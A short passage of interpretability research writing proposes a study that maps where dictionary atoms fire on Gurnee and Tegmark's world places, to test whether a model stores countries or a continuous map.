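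Such a study could run Gurnee and Tegmark's world places through a model and map the region where each atom fires. If the model stores only countries, the edges of these regions should follow national borders and stay there when the dictionary is enlarged or retrained. If it stores a continuous map, the regions should overlap and cross borders, and their edges should shift when the dictionary changes in these ways. The study would have to sample places evenly, so that differences in how often text mentions them don't set the edges.
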